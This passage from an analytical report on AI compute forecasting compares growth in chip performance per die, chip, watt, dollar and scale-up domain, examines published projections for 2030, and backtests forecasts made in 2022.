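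Less unusual improvements are also large:

- Patel and colleagues report that B200 output doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, and that AMD's software improved by up to a factor of two from December to January.
- The Decoder attributes a 2.7-fold rise in Nvidia's MLPerf results to software on the same hardware.
- HardverFokusz.hu reports a further improvement of up to 1.6-fold between the April and September 2026 rounds.
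- Multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens in one of Patel and colleagues' tests.

Newer chips tend to gain more from software updates because their software is less mature. Over four months, B200 output doubled at some speeds, while one H200 configuration didn't improve because it was already close to its limit. At those speeds, the measured gain from Hopper to Blackwell would have doubled with no change in hardware.

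Immature software can also distort a comparison within one generation. From the GB200 to the GB300, Patel and colleagues measured gains of up to 1.5-fold at 8 bits but only 1.1-fold at 4 bits. This is nearly the reverse of the change in peak rates, which rose more at 4 bits. They suggested that the new chip's software was not yet fully optimised.

Some software changes only trade response time for output. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that raised output on DeepSeek V4 Pro by 141% but lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. A benchmark that did not measure this wait would show a large improvement, although many users would find the service worse.

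### Short series and changing tests

Benchmarks change too often to provide a long trend. MLCommons lists 17 tasks that have appeared in MLPerf Training. Ten had gone by version 5.0, and only one of the remaining seven, fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, is among the seven tasks in version 6.1. Two of the seven tasks changed between the June and November 2026 rounds. MLPerf Endpoints is changing even faster. In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave published a version 0.7 result on DeepSeek-R1, and by November Nvidia's main comparison used Kimi K3.

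Benchmarks need updating because an unchanged test soon measures work that customers no longer do, and companies tune their systems for the test. But an old chip may have no result on the new test. Hopper struggles to serve Kimi K3 on AgentX, and SemiAnalysis has no H200 results for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 103 tokens a second or above.

Record training times are not a substitute for per-chip performance, because the size of the cluster changes too. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported training DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 Blackwell chips. The November round used an eighth as many chips, 1,024 GB300s, and took about four times as long, so each chip in the larger cluster did about half as much useful work per minute.

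The gains from successive generations can't simply be multiplied to link the tests, because one test ran DeepSeek R1 at 71 tokens a second and the other ran Kimi K3 at 50, and in both the older chip was serving very few users. Multiplying the 26-fold gain per chip from the H100 to the GB300 by the 28-fold gain from the GB300 to Rubin gives about 730-fold in four years, but that figure doesn't describe any actual workload. Peak 8-bit arithmetic per chip rose only about ninefold over the same two steps. A meaningful series would need the same model and speed target throughout, with current software on every chip.

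## How far the forecasts diverge

From the H100 to the GB300, the choice of unit changes the gain in peak arithmetic by a factor of 18. For a single chip, switching from peak arithmetic to measured output changes the gain by a factor of up to 14. These are the gains in each unit, with annual growth in the peak rate over three years:

| Unit | Peak 8-bit rate | Growth per year | Modelled capacity for agents | Measured output on DeepSeek R1 |
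|---|---|---|---|---|
| mm² of silicon | 1.20–1.26 | 6–8% | – | – |
| die | 1.26 | 8% | – | – |
| chip | 2.53 | 36% | 25 | 12–36 |
| rack | 5.7 | 78% | – | – |
| scale-up domain | 22.7 | 183% | – | – |
| rated watt, chip only | 1.26 | 8% | – | – |
| rated watt, whole machine | 1.7 | 20% | 17 | 7.6–23 |
| facility watt | 1.7 | 20% | – | – |
| dollar, chip price | 1.55 | 16% | – | – |
| dollar, complete machine | 1.44 | 13% | 14 | 6–18 |
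| capital dollar, with building | 1.55 | 16% | – | – |

The rack row compares 32 H100s with 72 GB300 chips. In the last column, the lower gains are for serving each user 45 tokens a second, and the higher gains are for serving each user 97 tokens a second. The dollar figures in that column are based on an owner's hourly costs instead of a purchase price.

The figures for the die and the scale-up domain differ by a factor of 18 because the number of dies per domain grew by that factor. In the watt and dollar rows, the gains in peak arithmetic are between 1.26 and 1.7, but the gain in measured output per dollar reaches 18 for a complete machine.

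### Four years at the published rates

Long-running trends differ much less than these figures for a single step. Extending an annual growth factor g from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 gives a total of g⁴:

| Series | Growth per year (90% interval) | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip: peak 16-bit rate | 36% (28–48%) | 3.4 (2.7–4.8) |
| Watt: leading supercomputers, facility power | 34% (25–43%) | 3.2 (2.4–4.2) |
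| Watt: leading chips, rated power | 40% | 3.8 |
| Dollar: leading supercomputers, hardware cost | 36% (29–42%) | 3.4 (2.8–4.1) |
| Dollar: AI chips sold since 2023 | 49% (36–66%) | 4.9 (3.4–7.6) |

The interval in the first row belongs to a nearly identical estimate of 38% that Pilz and colleagues quote from Rahman's work.

The central estimates range from 3.2 to 4.9, a factor of 1.5. The interval for the last row spans a factor of 2.2, and the interval for chips spans a factor of 1.8. In three of the four series with an interval, uncertainty about the rate matters more than the choice between chip, watt and dollar.

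Part of the reason is that the chip and supercomputer series mostly describe hardware with one die per chip. Growth rates for the different units have diverged since then. If the gains from the H100 to the GB300 continued at the same annual rate for four more years, peak arithmetic would rise 1.4-fold per die, 1.8-fold per dollar of chip price, 2.0-fold per rated watt of a whole machine and 3.4-fold per chip. Peak arithmetic per scale-up domain would rise 64-fold, which would require about 6,800 dies in one domain, up from 144. Google's pods already have more than 18,000 compute dies, but the largest future Nvidia rack described so far, the NVL576, would have 576.

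Forecasting per dollar therefore gives either 4.9 or 1.8, depending on which past period the forecaster extends. Part of the gap comes from using the GB300's 4-bit rate. Using its 8-bit rate lowers the higher figure to about 3.8.

Rates from different series can also contradict each other. Growth of 36% a year per chip and 49% per dollar would together mean that the price of a chip falls by about 9% a year, but it rose by about 18% a year from the H100 to the GB300. Growth of 36% per chip and 34–40% per watt would mean that power per chip stays almost constant, but rated power doubled between those two chips. A forecaster who needs rates in several units should calculate them all from the same set of hardware.

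Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, shows how much the number format matters to the chip trend. Its dense 8-bit rate is 3.5 times the GB300's, slightly more than the growth projected by the trend for the whole period to 2030. Its 16-bit rate is only 1.6 times the GB300's, or about a year and a half of growth on the trend.

### Why the inference gap should not be compounded

Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If these rates held for four years, agent capacity would grow 448-fold and 8-bit computing power 46-fold. The gap between the two measures would widen from a factor of 1.8 after one year to a factor of 10 after four.

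That calculation treats a change in the mix of chips as a permanent source of growth. By Li's index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has 25 times the agentic capacity of an H100 and 2.53 times the computing power, or about 9.9 times as much capacity per unit of computing power. Replacing an entire fleet of H100s with GB300s would therefore raise that ratio about 9.9-fold, but only once. Compounding the gap for four years assumes that whole gain, even if the fleet already contains many GB300s at the start.

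Suppose that the world owned only these two chips and bought only GB300s during the year. To match both growth rates, the GB300s would have had to provide 38% of all computing power at the start:

starting capacity = 0.62 + 0.38 × 9.9 ≈ 4.4,

ending capacity = 0.62 + 1.98 × 9.9 ≈ 20.2.

Capacity grows 4.6-fold over the year, and GB300s end it with 76% of the computing power. Replacing the remaining H100s with GB300s of equal total computing power would then raise capacity per unit of computing power by only another 27%. Including that gain, if computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, capacity would grow about 58-fold over four more years, far less than the 448-fold growth that would result from repeating the 4.6-fold increase each year.

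The real fleet also contains Google, Amazon and AMD chips, so these shares are not estimates of its makeup. A new generation could also reopen the gap, and Rubin's results for agents suggest it may. But the gap would keep growing at the same rate only if memory, links and domain size kept improving faster than arithmetic and users kept running models that needed those improvements.

The starting gain is also uncertain, even when the unit is fixed. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack has up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an eight-chip H200 server on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times on the larger Kimi K3. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives AgentPerf results of 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, a 24-fold gain. Per chip, the results are 57.5 and 1.4 agents, a 41-fold gain.

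Software adds to the uncertainty. SemiAnalysis explains that in tests with agents, the system has to send each conversation to chips that already hold its cache, or move the cache between chips and slower memory. A forecast based on these results therefore includes an assumption about how well future software will do this.

### Totals need a separate forecast

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, or 39-fold over four years. This is much faster than any of the long-run rates per chip, watt or dollar because it includes growth in the amount of hardware. At the published rates, a 39-fold increase would need about 11 times as many chips, 10 to 12 times as much power or 8 times as much spending.

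The forecast also depends on the base period. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022, which would compound to 119-fold over four years. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that growth may slow further from the newer 2.5-fold rate, but the evidence for this isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

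Converting the total into physical quantities shows how demanding the trend is. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. The stock had tripled during that year, so sales in 2025 were about 13 million. If sales grew 2.5-fold every year, they would reach 1.3 billion H100-equivalents in 2030. Starting from the GB300 and applying the long-run rates, that year's purchases would require:

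- about $4.4 trillion for chips alone, or $2.9 trillion to $6.4 trillion across the dollar trend's interval
- about 150 million chips
- roughly 300 to 420 gigawatts of new facility power.

In 2025, buyers spent about $196 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's price series, so spending would have to rise more than 20-fold in five years to sustain the growth in total sales. That growth will have to slow unless spending and power supplies expand enormously or hardware improves much faster than its long-run trends. A forecast of efficiency alone can't determine which of these will happen.

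Epoch AI's May 2026 projection extends its higher rate for inference capacity, 3.4-fold a year, to 2032, which would be 134-fold over four years. Epoch AI expects computing power to limit capacity in the long run, and much of the difference from 39-fold probably comes from an earlier, higher estimate of growth in computing power.

### Published forecasts and their units

Pilz and colleagues project the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 by extending separate trends from xAI's Colossus, which in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. The 2030 machine would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of facility power. Its peak 16-bit performance would equal that of 20 million H100s.

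Each chip would therefore have to match the 16-bit performance of 10 H100s, about 2.5 times Rubin's rate. It would account for $100,000 of hardware and 4.5 kilowatts of facility power, compared with about $42,000 and 2.3 to 2.6 kilowatts for a GB300. The projection thus depends on chips continuing to get larger, cost more and use more power.

Pilz and colleagues think the chips and money are attainable but expect power to be the main constraint, since 9 gigawatts at one site is roughly the output of nine nuclear reactors. Companies could instead train across several sites. The largest single machine would then be a poor guide to the largest training run, even if the trend for total computing power continued.

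Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) forecasts the number of operations in one training run. It estimates the largest run that power, chip supply, data and communication delays would each allow. The limit from power is about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, and the limit from chip supply is about 9 × 10²⁹, or 4.5 times as high.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 6 gigawatts, assuming that each watt of capacity supports 24 times as many operations over the run as it did for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024. More efficient hardware accounts for a factor of 4, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic for a factor of 2 and longer runs for a factor of 3. With only the hardware improvement, the run would need about 36 gigawatts.

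Epoch AI later extended the trends in compute, power and data again for a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It concluded that each potential bottleneck up to 2030 could probably be overcome.

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, starts from supply-chain bottlenecks and counts the world's compute in H100-equivalents. In it, the stock grows 2.25-fold a year to 100 million by the end of 2027. Chips equivalent to 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, so the total would have to grow 2.2-fold a year on average to reach that level. If sales instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the total would be about 137 million.

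Dean also assumed a roughly twofold gain from Blackwell to Rubin after adjusting for die size. Both generations have two nearly full-size compute dies per chip. The actual gain is 1.6-fold at 16 bits and 3.5-fold at 8 bits, so twofold was reasonable only as a compromise between the two formats.

The forecast is weaker on inference. It treats processing performance as "a strong proxy for inference compute", but for the GB300 the arithmetic rate and Li's index for agents differ by a factor of ten. A later forecast of global compute, written for the Europe 2031 scenario, draws heavily on AI 2027, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence for either.

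*Predicting GPU Performance*, published by Epoch AI in 2022, forecasts the limits of a single graphics processor's performance in 32-bit arithmetic. In its model, based on 1,948 processors released from 2006 to 2021, nearly all progress comes from smaller transistors and more processing cores. The paper predicts that transistors will stop shrinking between 2027 and 2035, with peak performance between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

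The GB300 reaches only about 0.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, just below that range, but 2.5 × 10¹⁵ in dense 16-bit tensor arithmetic, well above it. The 16-bit figure doesn't disprove the prediction, which covers a different format, but the prediction is no longer much use for estimating the limits of AI chips. A limit on transistor size also doesn't determine the limit per chip once designers can add a second die and double the number of cores.

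### One project in 2030, from three starting points

The supercomputer projection gives amounts of money, electrical power and chips for what is meant to be the same machine. If we fix only one of these at a time, we get three estimates of the computing power a project could have at the end of 2030.

The calculation begins with the GB300, because Rubin provided only about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. It uses a price of $41,700 per chip in a complete machine and facility power of 2.25 to 2.63 kilowatts per chip. The final column applies the four-year growth factors from the published trends.

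| Fixed resource | GB300 chips, millions | H100-equivalents using GB300s, millions | H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 4.8 | 12 | 60 (41–92) |
| 9 gigawatts | 3.4–4.0 | 8.7–10 | 28–39 |
| 2 million chips | 2.0 | 5.1 | 17 (14–24) |

The central budget-based forecast is 3.5 times the chip-based forecast. Most of that gap exists before any extrapolation, because $200 billion would already buy 4.8 million GB300 chips. The difference in growth rates accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4.

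The budget-based forecast depends most on how quickly performance per dollar improves. If it grows at 16% a year, as it did in the standard step, $200 billion buys 22 million H100-equivalents instead of 60 million. The price also omits the network between machines. A company that designs its own chips might start from a much lower price, as Google does.

The forecast based on power supply depends mainly on how fast peak arithmetic per watt grows. If it grows 20% a year, as it did from the H100 server to the GB300 rack, 9 gigawatts would support only 18 to 21 million H100-equivalents. Assuming a building overhead of 1.2 instead of 1.4 changes the result by just 17%.

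The number of dies in each chip matters most for the chip supply. With dies improving by 8% a year, 2 million two-die chips would provide about 7 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The same number of four-die chips would provide 14 million, and eight-die chips 27 million. A contract for a fixed number of chips therefore gives little information about computing power unless it also specifies the product.

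A project facing all three limits could have no more than the smallest of the three answers, 17 million by the central estimates, which is close to the original projection of 20 million. The money and power answers are higher because they apply the long-run efficiency trends to today's GB300, while the projection lets price and power per chip keep rising.

For the whole world, the number of chips is much less certain than the performance of each one. Pilz and colleagues start from annual production of either 2 million or 4.5 million chips and apply growth of 1.3-fold or 2-fold a year:

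low estimate = 2 million × 1.3⁵ ≈ 7.4 million,

high estimate = 4.5 million × 2⁵ = 144 million.

These totals differ by a factor of 8.6 because of the growth assumption and by a further factor of 2.25 because of the starting number. The low path's figure of 2.6 million chips for 2026 already looks too low. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in one quarter of that year, an annual rate of 3.2 million from a single supplier.

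### A backtest from 2022

Forecasts made in 2022 by extending past growth rates would have differed by unit. Epoch AI's price study from that year found that performance grew 35% a year per chip and 33% a year per dollar. Epoch AI didn't publish its rate for performance per watt, 29% a year for ordinary graphics processors, until 2023, but the data end in 2021, so a forecaster could have calculated it in 2022. The rate for the scale-up domain, 41% a year, is based on only two machines, Nvidia's DGX-2 and DGX H100.

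The test covers the four years from the H100 to Rubin. For dollars, it covers only the three years to the GB300, because there is no comparable price estimate for Rubin.

| Unit | Forecast gain | Actual gain, 16-bit | Actual ÷ forecast | Actual gain, 8-bit | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| Die | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Rated watt, chip only | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
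| Rated watt, whole machine | 2.8 | 1.5–2.1 | 0.5–0.7 | 3.2–4.5 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Scale-up domain | 4.0 | 36 | 9 | 80 | 20 |
| Dollar, over three years | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The domain forecast is by far the worst, because machines had eight or 16 chips in the period used to estimate its growth, and nothing in that trend indicated a jump to 72. For the chip, die and watt, the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic changes the result by a factor of 2.2, so no unit is clearly best. The watt forecast for the chip alone is nearly perfect at 8 bits but more than double the actual value at 16 bits.

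The original rates describe ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In that format, the chip forecast was a 2.5-fold gain from the H100 to the GB300, but the actual gain was 1.2-fold. The better match at 16 bits therefore depends partly on the shift to tensor cores.

The dollar forecast missed by 17%, measured from the H100's early price in constant dollars. Its original 95% interval would have given a gain between 2.1 and 2.5, above the actual 1.9. That interval reflects uncertainty in the average trend but omits much of the variation between individual products. Extended to 2026, the trend would match a Rubin chip's 8-bit performance if the chip cost about $93,000 in 2025 dollars, and its 16-bit performance if it cost about $43,000.

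Average purchases followed the old dollar trend more closely. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series rose 2.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2025, or 2.1-fold with the GB300 counted at 8 bits. At the 2022 rate, it would have risen 2.2-fold. Averaging across purchases smooths out some of the differences between products, but the GB300 still made up more than half of the final quarter's spending.

The results also depend on the starting chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s and 39,000 H100s in 2022. Using the A100 as the typical chip of 2022 raises the 16-bit gain to Rubin from 4.0x to 12.8x, almost four times the forecast. But that compares a chip already in mass use with one that has just been released. Measured over the six years between the two chips' releases, the actual gain is about twice the forecast.

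The sample is very small. Except for the average purchases, every test compares one pair of Nvidia products, and the rows use mostly the same specifications, so the six results aren't independent. Rubin's power ratings are also uncertain.

The supercomputer projection, which starts in 2025, can also be checked early. Pilz and colleagues projected that a leading machine in June 2026 would have 300,000 chips, need 600 megawatts and match the computing power of 500,000 H100s. In spring 2026, Epoch AI put the New Carlisle site at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts. The projection was therefore too low by a factor of 1.4 for computing power and 1.8 for facility power.

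The chip count was probably further off. If New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, it needs about a million of them for that much computing power, more than three times the projected number. Planned sites are also ahead of the trend. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about twice what the projection implies for that date.
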